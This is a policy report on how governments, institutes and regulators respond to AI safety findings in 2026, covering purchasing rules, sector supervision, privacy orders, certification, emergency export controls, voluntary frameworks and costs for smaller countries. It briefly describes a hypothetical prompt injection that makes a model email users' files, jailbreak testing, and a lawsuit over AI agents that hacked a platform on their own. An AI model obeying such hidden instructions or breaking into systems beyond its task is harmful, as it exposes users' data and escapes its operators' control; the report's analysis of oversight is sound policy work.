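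Governments have legitimate reasons for some of this. An attacker who uses an AI agent against a power grid may leave the only evidence in a developer's logs, and warning the attacker would be foolish. That supports access to specific records for a particular investigation, ideally with a judge's approval, but it does not justify a standing right to search everyone's conversations.

Governments are also becoming large users of AI. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* warns that people cannot see how AI systems in public services store and process data about them, whether officials build or buy the systems. A safety institute that tests a benefits chatbot will therefore handle records from one part of the state on behalf of another, and claimants can seldom refuse to deal with either.

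India's proposals already include some safeguards. Besides confidential reporting, the guidelines recommend that the database draw on smaller local databases held by regulators, so that not every file has to be stored in one place. They also recommend keeping complaints by individuals separate from the incident database. These protections are sensible, but they are recommendations that a later government could drop without asking parliament.

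Aviation has a stronger model. In the United States, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation staff, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its database. Regulations forbid the FAA to use the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. An AI safety institute without enforcement powers would be fairly well suited to NASA's role. The legislature would have to bar police and regulators from using the institute's files against people who submit reports or appear in them, and decide which serious crimes to exclude from that protection. It could also require the institute to log every search of the database and have an outside auditor read the log.

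## How a finding leads to action when there is no general AI law

Suppose Canada's AI safety institute finds that a hidden instruction in an uploaded document can make a popular American model email a user's other files to a stranger. Hospitals, banks and federal departments all use the model. The institute cannot order the developer to fix it, so it must either persuade the developer or pass the finding to someone with authority over part of the problem. A country without a comprehensive AI law has about six ways to act on such a finding.

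| Route | Whom it binds | Speed | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the developer | Nobody | Hours to weeks | Developers who refuse; copies of open-weight models |
| Public purchasing rules | Officials, and vendors through their contracts | Same day for new purchases; sometimes years for existing contracts | Private and personal use |
| Sector supervision | Licensed firms | Days for an urgent order; months or years for new guidance | Developers and users without a licence |
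| Privacy orders | Organisations that handle personal data | Days in Brazil; years in Canada | Faults that involve no personal data |
| Standards and certification | Companies that want or need a certificate | Months | Uncertified products; changes made after the check |
| Emergency security powers | Companies within the government's reach | Hours | Foreign developers, published weights, most everyday harms |

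### Asking the developer

The institute would normally contact the developer first, because only the developer can repair a model that runs on its own servers. Blocking the hidden instruction with a filter may take hours, while retraining the model may take weeks. The developer has its own reasons to help, since it would lose customers if files were stolen. But it also decides whether a fault is serious enough to fix.

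Before Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thought perfect resistance was impossible, so it decided to accept that narrower jailbreaks would exist and to rely on monitoring to catch people using them. It kept customers' data for 30 days for this monitoring, a policy it admitted was unpopular with them. The US government soon disagreed with Anthropic about how much risk was tolerable.

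An institute could strengthen its position by agreeing with developers in advance on deadlines for fixing flaws. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the company 90 days to fix it before they publish. An AI institute could do the same, but it would have to publish a warning without the method, because a working jailbreak is useful to attackers. Deadlines help less with open-weight models, because the developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

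### The government as a customer

Governments can refuse to buy or use a faulty system without passing any law. Japan's 2026 guideline on generative AI in government relies on this power and includes checks before use and after major model updates. If Japan's safety institute reported the file-stealing fault, a ministry's chief AI officer could stop staff from using the model that day. The developer would have no legal duty to repair the fault, but might lose the ministry's business.

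That threat works better when the contract provides for it. A ministry can require the vendor to announce model updates, preserve logs, allow outside tests and accept a suspension after a serious finding. Without such terms, officials may have to keep paying for a system they have switched off, or wait for the contract to expire. Purchasing rules also don't cover private clinics, and they may not cover an official who pastes documents into a free chatbot.

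Governments can also use their purchasing power against cautious companies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that in March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the department could use its models. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. Whether a purchasing rule improves safety therefore depends on the buyer's reasons for applying it. Published criteria would make it easier to tell whether a decision was based on safety or on a dispute with the company.

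### Banks and other supervised firms

A sector supervisor has authority over firms that need its permission to operate. The United Arab Emirates' central bank, for example, expects a yearly outside review of AI suppliers. This is only guidance, but a bank that ignored it would have to explain itself to the authority that licenses it. If a safety institute found a fault in a model and told the central bank, supervisors could ask every bank whether it used the model and what it had done about the fault.

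With only the annual review, the fault could stay in place for most of a year. A bank might also struggle to get a foreign developer to share its test results, especially if the bank is a small customer. If the supervisor asked twenty banks to request the same evidence, they would have a better chance of getting it.

In Britain, a 2023 statute lets financial regulators act directly on suppliers to the financial sector. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then demand information from it and give it directions. The Treasury could designate an AI developer without any AI law, but the regulators' powers would cover only the developer's services to the financial sector.

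Medical device law provides stronger remedies but covers fewer products. Canada's health minister can order the recall of a medical device, which can be software, if it poses a serious or imminent risk of injury. This power probably does not cover a general-purpose chatbot that nobody sells as a medical device, even if nurses routinely ask it about doses. Supervisors therefore need to know how the firms they oversee use AI, as well as which products those firms have bought.

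### Privacy orders

The file-stealing fault exposes personal data, so a privacy regulator could pursue the developer and the hospitals and banks that use its model. Brazil's regulator stopped Meta's training within days, while Canada's joint investigation of OpenAI took about three years. A safety institute could speed up such a case by supplying a test that reproduces the fault. But the regulator would have no case if the same hidden instruction deleted a factory's production schedule, because no personal data would be involved.

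### Certificates

A certificate shows buyers that an outside organisation has checked a product or company against a standard. Someone has to write the standard, someone has to decide which organisations may certify, and the certifier has to check again later whether the product or company still complies. If an institute finds a fault, the certifier can suspend the certificate.

Canada's planned Trusted AI Certification would be voluntary, so its effect would depend on buyers asking for it. The federal government could create that demand by refusing to buy uncertified systems for sensitive work. It has not yet made clear whether the scheme would certify products or company procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers procedures, so a company could satisfy it with a sound process for handling faults and still sell a model that steals files.

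Certification may also change less than its supporters hope. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI rules are easier to satisfy one market at a time than privacy rules were. To comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies rebuilt their data systems and had no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write better documents for the strict markets. Others point out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. Both arguments suggest Canada would get more from requiring a model to pass a test than from checking paperwork. But a foreign developer might skip a demanding voluntary certificate in a market of Canada's size.

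In the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own commercial law, a 2023 regulation on autonomous systems restricts high-risk processing of personal data. Companies may use an AI system commercially for this purpose only if it meets the data protection commissioner's audit and certification requirements. This lets a privacy regulator set conditions before the system is used. The commissioner also accredits the certifiers and can remove one who passes everything. This power is useful because applicants usually pay their certifiers, who may not want to lose a client.

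The scheme applies only in the zone, and only where a system processes personal data. A model that helps with a cyberattack but handles no client records needs no certificate. Suspending a certificate is also a slow response to an emergency, because it stops new purchases sooner than it stops a system already running.

### Emergency powers and the withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States took one of the world's most capable models out of use within hours. Security researchers at Amazon, which develops its own models, had reportedly found a way round the guardrails of Anthropic's Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary about this, and that about a day later, on 12 June, the commerce secretary sent Anthropic a letter. The letter required a licence before any "foreign person" could use either model,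 including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the problem was a narrow jailbreak that involved asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it argued that other public models could find the same ones. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic was right. Nothing public shows that the government's own testers checked Amazon's claim before the letter went out.

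The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The department cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the letter to foreigners from every country. It also had to show that using a chatbot counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But Fable 5's users see only its answers, never its weights or code, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

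The government's best reply is that a user could extract some of the technology without seeing the weights, through distillation, which means asking a model a vast number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this argument weak because the regulations do not treat handing over a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

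Commerce lifted the export controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and only after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The use of the emergency power ended in an agreement, but Anthropic made it while its best product was offline.

Export controls have large gaps as a safety tool. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that regulators designed them for items that move between countries, while a hosted model stays on American servers and only access crosses the border. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, but thinks the controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A letter to Moonshot AI about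 Kimi K3 would have achieved nothing, since the company is Chinese and anyone could soon download the model.

The episode also shows how little say other countries have. A foreign government's order would have cut off a Canadian hospital that relied on Fable 5 on a Friday evening, for reasons that Canada's safety institute could not examine.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that seemed to rule out anything like it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies through a classified test of cyber ability. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other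 trusted partners", who receive it before the public. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of possible gaps in the voluntary design: a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order also came with no new money. Companies that join may face probing questions about their training data and test results. The government would then hold a large store of sensitive details about the most capable models, and that store would attract attackers.

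The agencies finished the framework in early August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that White House officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it.

### Partnership, or licensing without a statute

In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". The framework is still secret, and Conner asks which models it covers, who may read it, and whether a developer that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. The last question directly affects AISI, given the September reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new models from it. Nobody outside the framework can tell whether those reports are connected to its terms.

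Conner made the fuller case in an earlier Center for American Progress article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which relies heavily on what happened to OpenAI. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned a general launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for one. Conner argues that no company would treat such a request as optional after what happened to Anthropic. A president could also use this informal power to favour friends, for example by giving one political party early access to a model before an election.

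These two articles count as one opinion because the same person wrote both. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion in June. When Trump signed the order, its author predicted that the voluntary program would become mandatory preapproval, and later saw the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

On the other reading, the government has built a flexible partnership and kept regulation light. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes an administration that briefly considered licensing, then backed away because it had little desire to regulate a booming industry. A voluntary framework can change as quickly as the models do, whereas Congress might take years to amend a statute. Keeping a cyber threshold secret is also reasonable, because developers who knew it could train a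 model to score just below it. The government held up Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 for less than three weeks each, which is less time than most licensing authorities take.

The CSIS reading fits the text of the order, and the licensing reading fits how the government behaved in June. The government used export law to take Fable 5 off the market and a request to delay the general launch of GPT-5.6. Fable 5 returned, and GPT-5.6 became widely available, only after officials were satisfied. Still, two cases within a month are too few to establish a settled system. The best test would be a developer that declined to join the framework and released a covered model anyway. If it faced no consequences, the framework could fairly be called voluntary. Even this would be hard for the public to check, because which models are covered is secret.

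An ordinary licensing system would also protect companies better. It would give them published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a court that could overturn it, none of which Fable 5's developer had at 5:21 pm on 12 June.

The critics mostly accept that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic supports such a power if it comes with a transparent statutory process. Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Rasser proposes a statutory agency to review the security of AI models, with remedies milder than a shutdown. Rasser answers the worry about industry capture with an example from June, when one company's unvalidated claim about another company's product reached a cabinet secretary and led to the product's removal from the market. This is a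 persuasive case against the present arrangement, but a new agency could still end up depending on the companies for its staff and information.

### The September commitment

The administration tried a gentler approach on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The controls should cover a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from breaking into other computer systems. The text left open whether these steps would later become law.

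Trump called the safety commitment with major AI developers "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, even though it could bring a deception case against a company that advertised an independent audit and never had one.

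In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but noted that other questions remained unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center was sceptical, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

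The companies have since set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring their external auditors, and they are to produce standards for their controls and hold board reviews in January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 6 December 2026). Each auditor will therefore start work before the standards exist. Auditors could help make the standards testable, but a company could also choose a lenient auditor first and write the standard afterwards.

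Auditing a company's controls is also different from testing its model. An auditor could confirm that a company investigates every jailbreak report within two days without learning whether the model can hack into a bank. A government could combine the two by giving the auditor its safety institute's findings and requiring a report on what the company did about each. The six companies have not promised anything like this.

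Courts offer a slower remedy in the meantime. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against computer intrusion and argue that OpenAI is liable even though the agents acted on their own. A win would give every developer a financial reason to act on warnings, but it would come long after the harm. This remedy also requires a victim who can sue, so it does not cover near misses.

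### Getting authorities to work together

At least four Canadian bodies would take an interest in our hypothetical file-stealing fault. The privacy commissioner would care about the leaked data, the cyber agency about the attack, the banking supervisor about the banks, and the safety institute about the model. Each might send the developer its own questionnaire, or leave the matter to the others.

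A lead-agency rule settles in advance who decides. Trump's June order assigned the NSA to designate covered models and the Treasury to run a clearinghouse that coordinates how software vulnerabilities are found and patches distributed. Axios noted that the order does not mention the American institute, CAISI, which had been testing models since the Biden years. Officials must consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, so they might still draw on its experience. But an intelligence agency decides which models are covered, which favours secrecy and a focus on cyberattacks. A lead agency that handled everyday harms would need different staff and more openness.

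Authorities also need legal permission to exchange information. In Canada, PIPEDA generally requires the privacy commissioner to keep the results of an investigation confidential. The exceptions include sharing with provincial and foreign privacy authorities, but the Canadian AI Safety Institute is not one of these. The commissioner may also disclose what is necessary to carry out an investigation, and so could probably show evidence to an institute expert who was helping with a case. It would be harder to tell the institute about a dangerous fault that investigators found by chance. A short amendment letting regulators exchange safety findings with the institute would fix this without giving the institute any power over companies.

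In a joint investigation, several regulators gather evidence once and share the work. Four Canadian privacy offices did this with OpenAI, so the company didn't have to answer four separate sets of questions. The offices still reached different conclusions on consent because they applied different statutes. The conclusions of a privacy regulator and a bank supervisor would diverge more, because the two would be answering different legal questions.

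Sharing experts is cheaper and may help sooner. In the Grok case, the privacy commissioner could not easily measure how often xAI's safeguards failed, which a safety institute knows how to do. The institute could lend the commissioner two testers for a month, who would work under the commissioner's powers and confidentiality rules. Developers might become warier of the institute if they met its staff again in an enforcement case. If it has enough staff, the institute could reduce this risk by never lending people who had tested the same company's models under a voluntary agreement.

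### India's governance group and Britain's forum of regulators

India and Britain have both created standing bodies to coordinate AI policy, but with very different members. Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that India's electronics and IT ministry, MeitY, announced the AI Governance and Economic Group on 13 April 2026 and set up a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, created in 2020, brings together four regulators that kept dealing with the same companies.

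| | India's governance group | India's expert committee | Britain's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw | The top official at MeitY | The member regulators' own chief executives |
| Members | A junior IT minister, senior advisers, officials from several ministries, a national security representative | Industry associations and academics | The competition, financial conduct, communications and privacy regulators |
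| Main work | Coordinating ministries, assessing AI's effect on jobs, planning deployment | Technical and strategic advice | Joint research, shared advice to companies, consistent rules |
| Privacy regulator included? | No | No | Yes |

India's group leaves out the Data Protection Board, the central bank, and the telecom, competition and securities regulators. Nadkarni notes that these omissions have raised public doubts about how comprehensive the arrangement is. The expert committee does include the Data Security Council of India, but that is an industry body, not a regulator. It also includes B. Ravindran, who has called for independent checks on AI systems.

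One argument for India's design is that ministers can settle a dispute between departments, which a forum of independent regulators cannot do. MeitY can also speak for privacy policy because it wrote the data protection rules, though writing rules is different from enforcing them. The Data Protection Board could not have filled a seat in any case, since it still had no members in mid-November. The group's tasks include sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", so it could respond to a safety finding by moving a use from "deploy" to "defer". A bank would take more notice of that decision if the central bank had taken part in it.

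The four regulators in Britain's forum have real powers over companies. Because the privacy regulator is one of them, the forum can give a bank one agreed answer about using customer data in a chatbot. In 2024 it opened a pilot service that gave companies joint advice on such questions. But the forum has no powers of its own and cannot make a member act. AISI is not a member, so its findings reach the regulators only if somebody passes them on. Health and many other sectors fall outside the forum.

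India could copy the useful part without changing the minister's group, by creating a second group for regulators and making the IndiaAI Safety Institute a member. The guidelines that created the existing structure are not legally binding, so the government could do this by announcement.

### India's delayed consultation paper

India may soon decide whether to keep relying on these routes. On 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month that would form the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The minister meant that the framework would need technology as well as legislation. For example, India's draft rules on AI-generated content would require platforms to embed a permanent identifier that lets an investigator trace a video to the system that made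 it.

The consultation paper was to focus mainly on safety, and Vaishnaw singled out deepfakes, which he said lead people into "believing wrong things". It would also cover training people in new skills and making sure that AI's progress leaves no one behind, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* also mentions psychological risks. Vaishnaw expected industry to take the main responsibility for preventing harm.

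Two weeks later, on 23 October, the minister went further and told a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law, although the government had said only months earlier that it did not need one covering all sectors (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). This was a considerable change, because India's guidelines depend on existing statutes and voluntary cooperation.

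The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December, about a month after it was due. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, and Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) linked it to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The ministry's reason has some merit, since a paper centred on deepfakes would look dated if AI had just changed the outlook for the encryption that protects bank transfers. But the models will have changed again by January, and a consultation paper is much easier to correct than a law.

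## What a country with limited means can build, share or borrow

Britain started its AI testing body with £100 million, more than most governments are likely to spend on one. A government with much less still needs its own staff for work that requires local knowledge or legal authority over domestic organisations. It can share work that is expensive to set up and much the same everywhere, and borrow findings that also apply at home.

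| Function | Build, share or borrow | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in incident reports | Build | Hospitals and banks need a local contact who knows their law and suppliers |
| Tests in local languages and for local uses | Build, or share with neighbours who speak the language | Foreign institutes seldom write them |
| Enforcing privacy law | Build | A foreign regulator cannot give orders to a local bank |
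| Test methods | Share | Results are comparable only if testers work the same way |
| Computing power | Share | One country's tests may leave the machines idle for months |
| Specialist laboratories for cyber or biological risks | Share | Few people can run them |
| Findings about what a model can do | Borrow | The model is the same everywhere |
| Test software | Borrow | Good tools are free |

Kenya does not need to repeat the British and American test of Kimi K3 against Chrome, because Kenyans use the same browser and can download the same model. But that test does not measure whether a chatbot gives safe advice on malaria drugs in Kiswahili, one of the languages in which automated judges did worst in Singapore's agent exercise.

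A country that borrows an institute's findings should check which version of the model the institute tested, how much computing power it allowed, and whether the safeguards were on. Computing power is harder to share when a test uses patient records, because privacy law may require the records to stay in the country.

### How ready 24 countries are

The widest recent comparison of countries' preparations comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation. In November 2026, its AI safety programme published an assessment by Qiao and colleagues of how ready 24 countries were to deal with risks from frontier AI. The assessment has six dimensions:

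- institutions
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
- monitoring and response
- accountability, including for AI agents and open models
- international cooperation and capacity building

The researchers divided these into 22 indicators and 130 narrower questions, which they answered using public information available up to 31 August 2026. They placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator and counted the top two tiers as "relatively stable" arrangements.

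| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | More than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Red-teaming and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
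| Data governance, supply-chain security and open-source governance | Fewer than 30% |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling how AI systems are deployed and what they may do | About a fifth |

In a sample of 24, fewer than 30 percent means seven countries at most, and a quarter means about six.

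The data governance indicator combines enforcement of data protection law with rules on training data, the security of bought-in components, and open models. A country with an active privacy regulator could score badly because it has no policy on open-weight models, so the result does not show that 70 percent of countries fail to enforce privacy law.

The results call for some caution because China is one of the countries assessed and the writing group came from Chinese universities, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the conference itself. Tao and Yin (2026) report in *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* that China's premier, Li Qiang, gave the keynote speech at the conference's summit that month. The programme also has a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who already held that role when it released an earlier report in 2025 (China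 Daily, 2025). Contributors ranged from Huawei and Baidu to the British Standards Institution. The researchers ask readers not to treat the results as a ranking, which is sensible for any comparison between China and its rivals. The finding that incident reporting is weak is more secure because Schwab and colleagues, working separately, reached it with a different method. Thirteen countries appear in both studies.

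Reliance on public documents is a bigger problem, because it may underrate a government that handles incidents quietly and overrate one that publishes an impressive plan. Some of the 130 questions cover evidence of activity, such as exercises or responses to real incidents, but even a real arrangement may work badly. Australia, for example, had a public address for reporting security flaws when OpenAI wrote to it about the Medicare break-in, but the news still took nine days to reach the country's AI Safety Institute.

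The evidence for poorer countries is thin. Only three of the study's 24 countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are in the low- and lower-middle-income group. On a dimension with four indicators, the group's result rests on 12 ratings, so changing one rating moves it by about eight percentage points. The researchers found this group about as ready overall as the upper-middle-income countries, and both groups well behind the rich countries. India's size and large technology industry make it a poor stand-in for Ethiopia, let alone for Kenya or Nigeria, which the study leaves out.

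### What the international network offers members and outsiders

Countries share test methods mainly through the international network of institutes. The network began in November 2024 and took its present name after talks in San Diego a year later. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Kenya, the European Union and eight rich countries.

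Members learn most by working on tests together. In the network's first pilot, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes weekly meetings at which the teams compared their methods. They recorded settings such as the randomness allowed in the model's answers and the maximum answer length. These settings can change a score even when the model and the questions stay the same, and a new tester working alone would take months to discover them all.

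Kenya joined the later exercises on several languages and on AI agents. Network members also met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, to discuss evaluation with companies and civil society groups.

Countries outside the network can use much of what it produces. NAAIMES (2026) wrote its best-practice guide for outside evaluators and expects governments beyond the network to need those evaluators' services. The pilot ran on two test platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, both free to download. A Nigerian university could rerun the pilot on the same model without asking permission.

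Countries outside the network miss its discussions and have no say in what it tests next. Membership does not give access to unreleased models, because each institute has to reach its own agreement with a developer. Kenya's membership therefore gives it better methods but no advance warning of what a new model can do.

China is setting up another source of help. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and China pledged training and cooperation for developing countries, according to China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026). A country short of money has good reason to accept training from both sides, but it should choose its own test questions, because a trainer may leave out subjects that embarrass the trainer's government or companies.

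The United Nations could offer a more neutral place to share. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University study of Britain, China, Singapore and South Korea, proposes a global benchmark for AI safety and more compatible rules for moving data across borders. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, funded the study. A global benchmark would save poor countries the cost of writing their own, but it could hardly cover every country's languages and medicines.

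Neighbouring countries can share the local work that a global body would neglect. Hausa speakers live in Niger as well as Nigeria, and Kiswahili is common across much of East Africa. If Kenya wrote 1,000 medical questions in Kiswahili, Tanzania could check them against its own drug names and clinical guidelines much faster than it could write a new set. Privacy regulators can also work together. Kenya's and Nigeria's both belong to the Network of African Data Protection Authorities, where they could plan a joint investigation of a chatbot, much as four Canadian privacy regulators did with OpenAI.

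### Kenya and Nigeria before their AI bills pass

Kenya and Nigeria each have an AI bill before parliament and no binding AI law in force. Schwab and colleagues place both bills among the most demanding in their sample for AI providers. Both would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, and Kenya's would also create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Either bill could take years to pass. Chile's AI bill has been before its legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect it to advance in its present form.

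Kenya and Nigeria already have privacy regulators. Their Data Protection Acts, passed in 2019 and 2023 respectively, require organizations to carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data and to notify the regulator within 72 hours of a serious breach. The acts also give people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes alone. A loan applicant in Nairobi therefore has a right on paper that one in Toronto lacks, although a bank might get around it by having an officer approve every refusal.

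The regulators have also acted against foreign technology companies. In 2025 Nigeria's commission fined Meta US$32.8 million over its use of Nigerians' data, and the case was later settled. In Kenya, the High Court ordered Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in return for cryptocurrency, to delete the biometric data it had collected there, partly because the project lacked an adequate impact assessment. The data protection commissioner had to supervise the deletion.

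An AI incident desk would be the most useful addition in Kenya. The government promised a reporting channel in its 2025 AI strategy but had not set one up by the end of July 2026. Until it does, the privacy regulator could add two questions to its breach form: whether an AI system was involved, and if so, which model and version. That would cost almost nothing and would make breaches involving AI easy to find later. But a clinic whose chatbot recommended the wrong dose would have no data breach to report, so the desk should also accept voluntary reports about harm of any kind.

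Nigeria's bill contains no duty to report incidents, but it would require a minister to publish a yearly assessment of compliance and of AI's effects on different sectors. A desk that takes voluntary incident reports could start collecting evidence for that assessment now. Nigeria also licenses private firms to audit companies' compliance with data protection law. The data protection commission could train some of them to test AI systems, so that auditors would be ready if the bill passed. Because these firms are paid by the companies they audit, the commission would need to recheck a sample of their work.

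Governments can sometimes change companies' behaviour before passing a law. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Chile's consumer agency issued a recommendation on AI transparency, which industry at first resisted, and that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. This is one person's account, and telling customers they are talking to a chatbot costs a company very little. Companies might be less willing to follow a recommendation to withdraw a profitable product.

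Kenya could also borrow some enforcement power from Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal for countries to keep incident databases that use the same categories of harm as the EU's code of practice, and to share them with the European AI Office. The Office could then use its legal powers over the model's developer. If the developer fixed the underlying model, Kenyans would probably benefit too. But the Office has no duty to act on their behalf, and the partner with more resources in such an arrangement tends to set the agenda.

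### What a minimal unit would cost

A small national unit could have ten technical staff, one secure test environment and an incident desk open day and night. The estimate below uses two levels of pay. The higher, about US$140,000 a year, is the midpoint of the £65,000 to £145,000 range that Britain's institute has advertised for most of its technical posts. The lower, US$60,000, is an assumption about what could attract a good engineer in a city such as Nairobi or Lagos.

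Staffing the desk around the clock takes five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,760 of them after holidays and sick leave.

The unit would rent a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips for the test environment, which is enough to run many open-weight models. Cloud companies charged roughly US$3 per chip per hour in 2025. At that rate, running the server all year would cost US$210,240 (8 chips × 8,760 hours × US$3).

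The unit would test 20 models a year on 1,000 questions in each of five languages, asking every question three times. That makes 300,000 answers. At 2,000 tokens each, the total is 600 million tokens, which would cost US$6,000 at an assumed price of US$10 per million.

Native speakers would spend half an hour writing each of the 5,000 questions, or 2,500 hours in total. Two reviewers would each check 6,000 of the answers at five minutes per answer, adding 1,000 hours. At an assumed US$15 an hour, the 3,500 hours would cost US$52,500.

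| Yearly cost in US dollars | Local pay | British-level pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ten technical staff at 60,000 or 140,000 | 600,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Five desk staff at 25,000 or 50,000 (assumed) | 125,000 | 250,000 |
| Pensions, insurance and recruitment, 30% of pay (assumed) | 217,500 | 495,000 |
| Eight rented chips | 210,240 | 210,240 |
| Isolated network, storage, monitoring and a security review (assumed) | 150,000 | 150,000 |
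| Model access for language tests | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Native speakers | 52,500 | 52,500 |
| Subtotal | 1,361,240 | 2,563,740 |
| Contingency, 15% (assumed) | 204,186 | 384,561 |
| **Total** | **1,565,426** | **2,948,301** |

The unit would therefore cost between about US$1.6 million and US$2.9 million a year, roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the C$10 million a year that Canada first gave its institute. These figures exclude office rent, and the largest open-weight models would need more than one such server. Staff pay makes up most of either budget, so the estimate depends much more on salaries than on chip prices. If chip prices doubled, the lower budget would rise by only about 15 percent.

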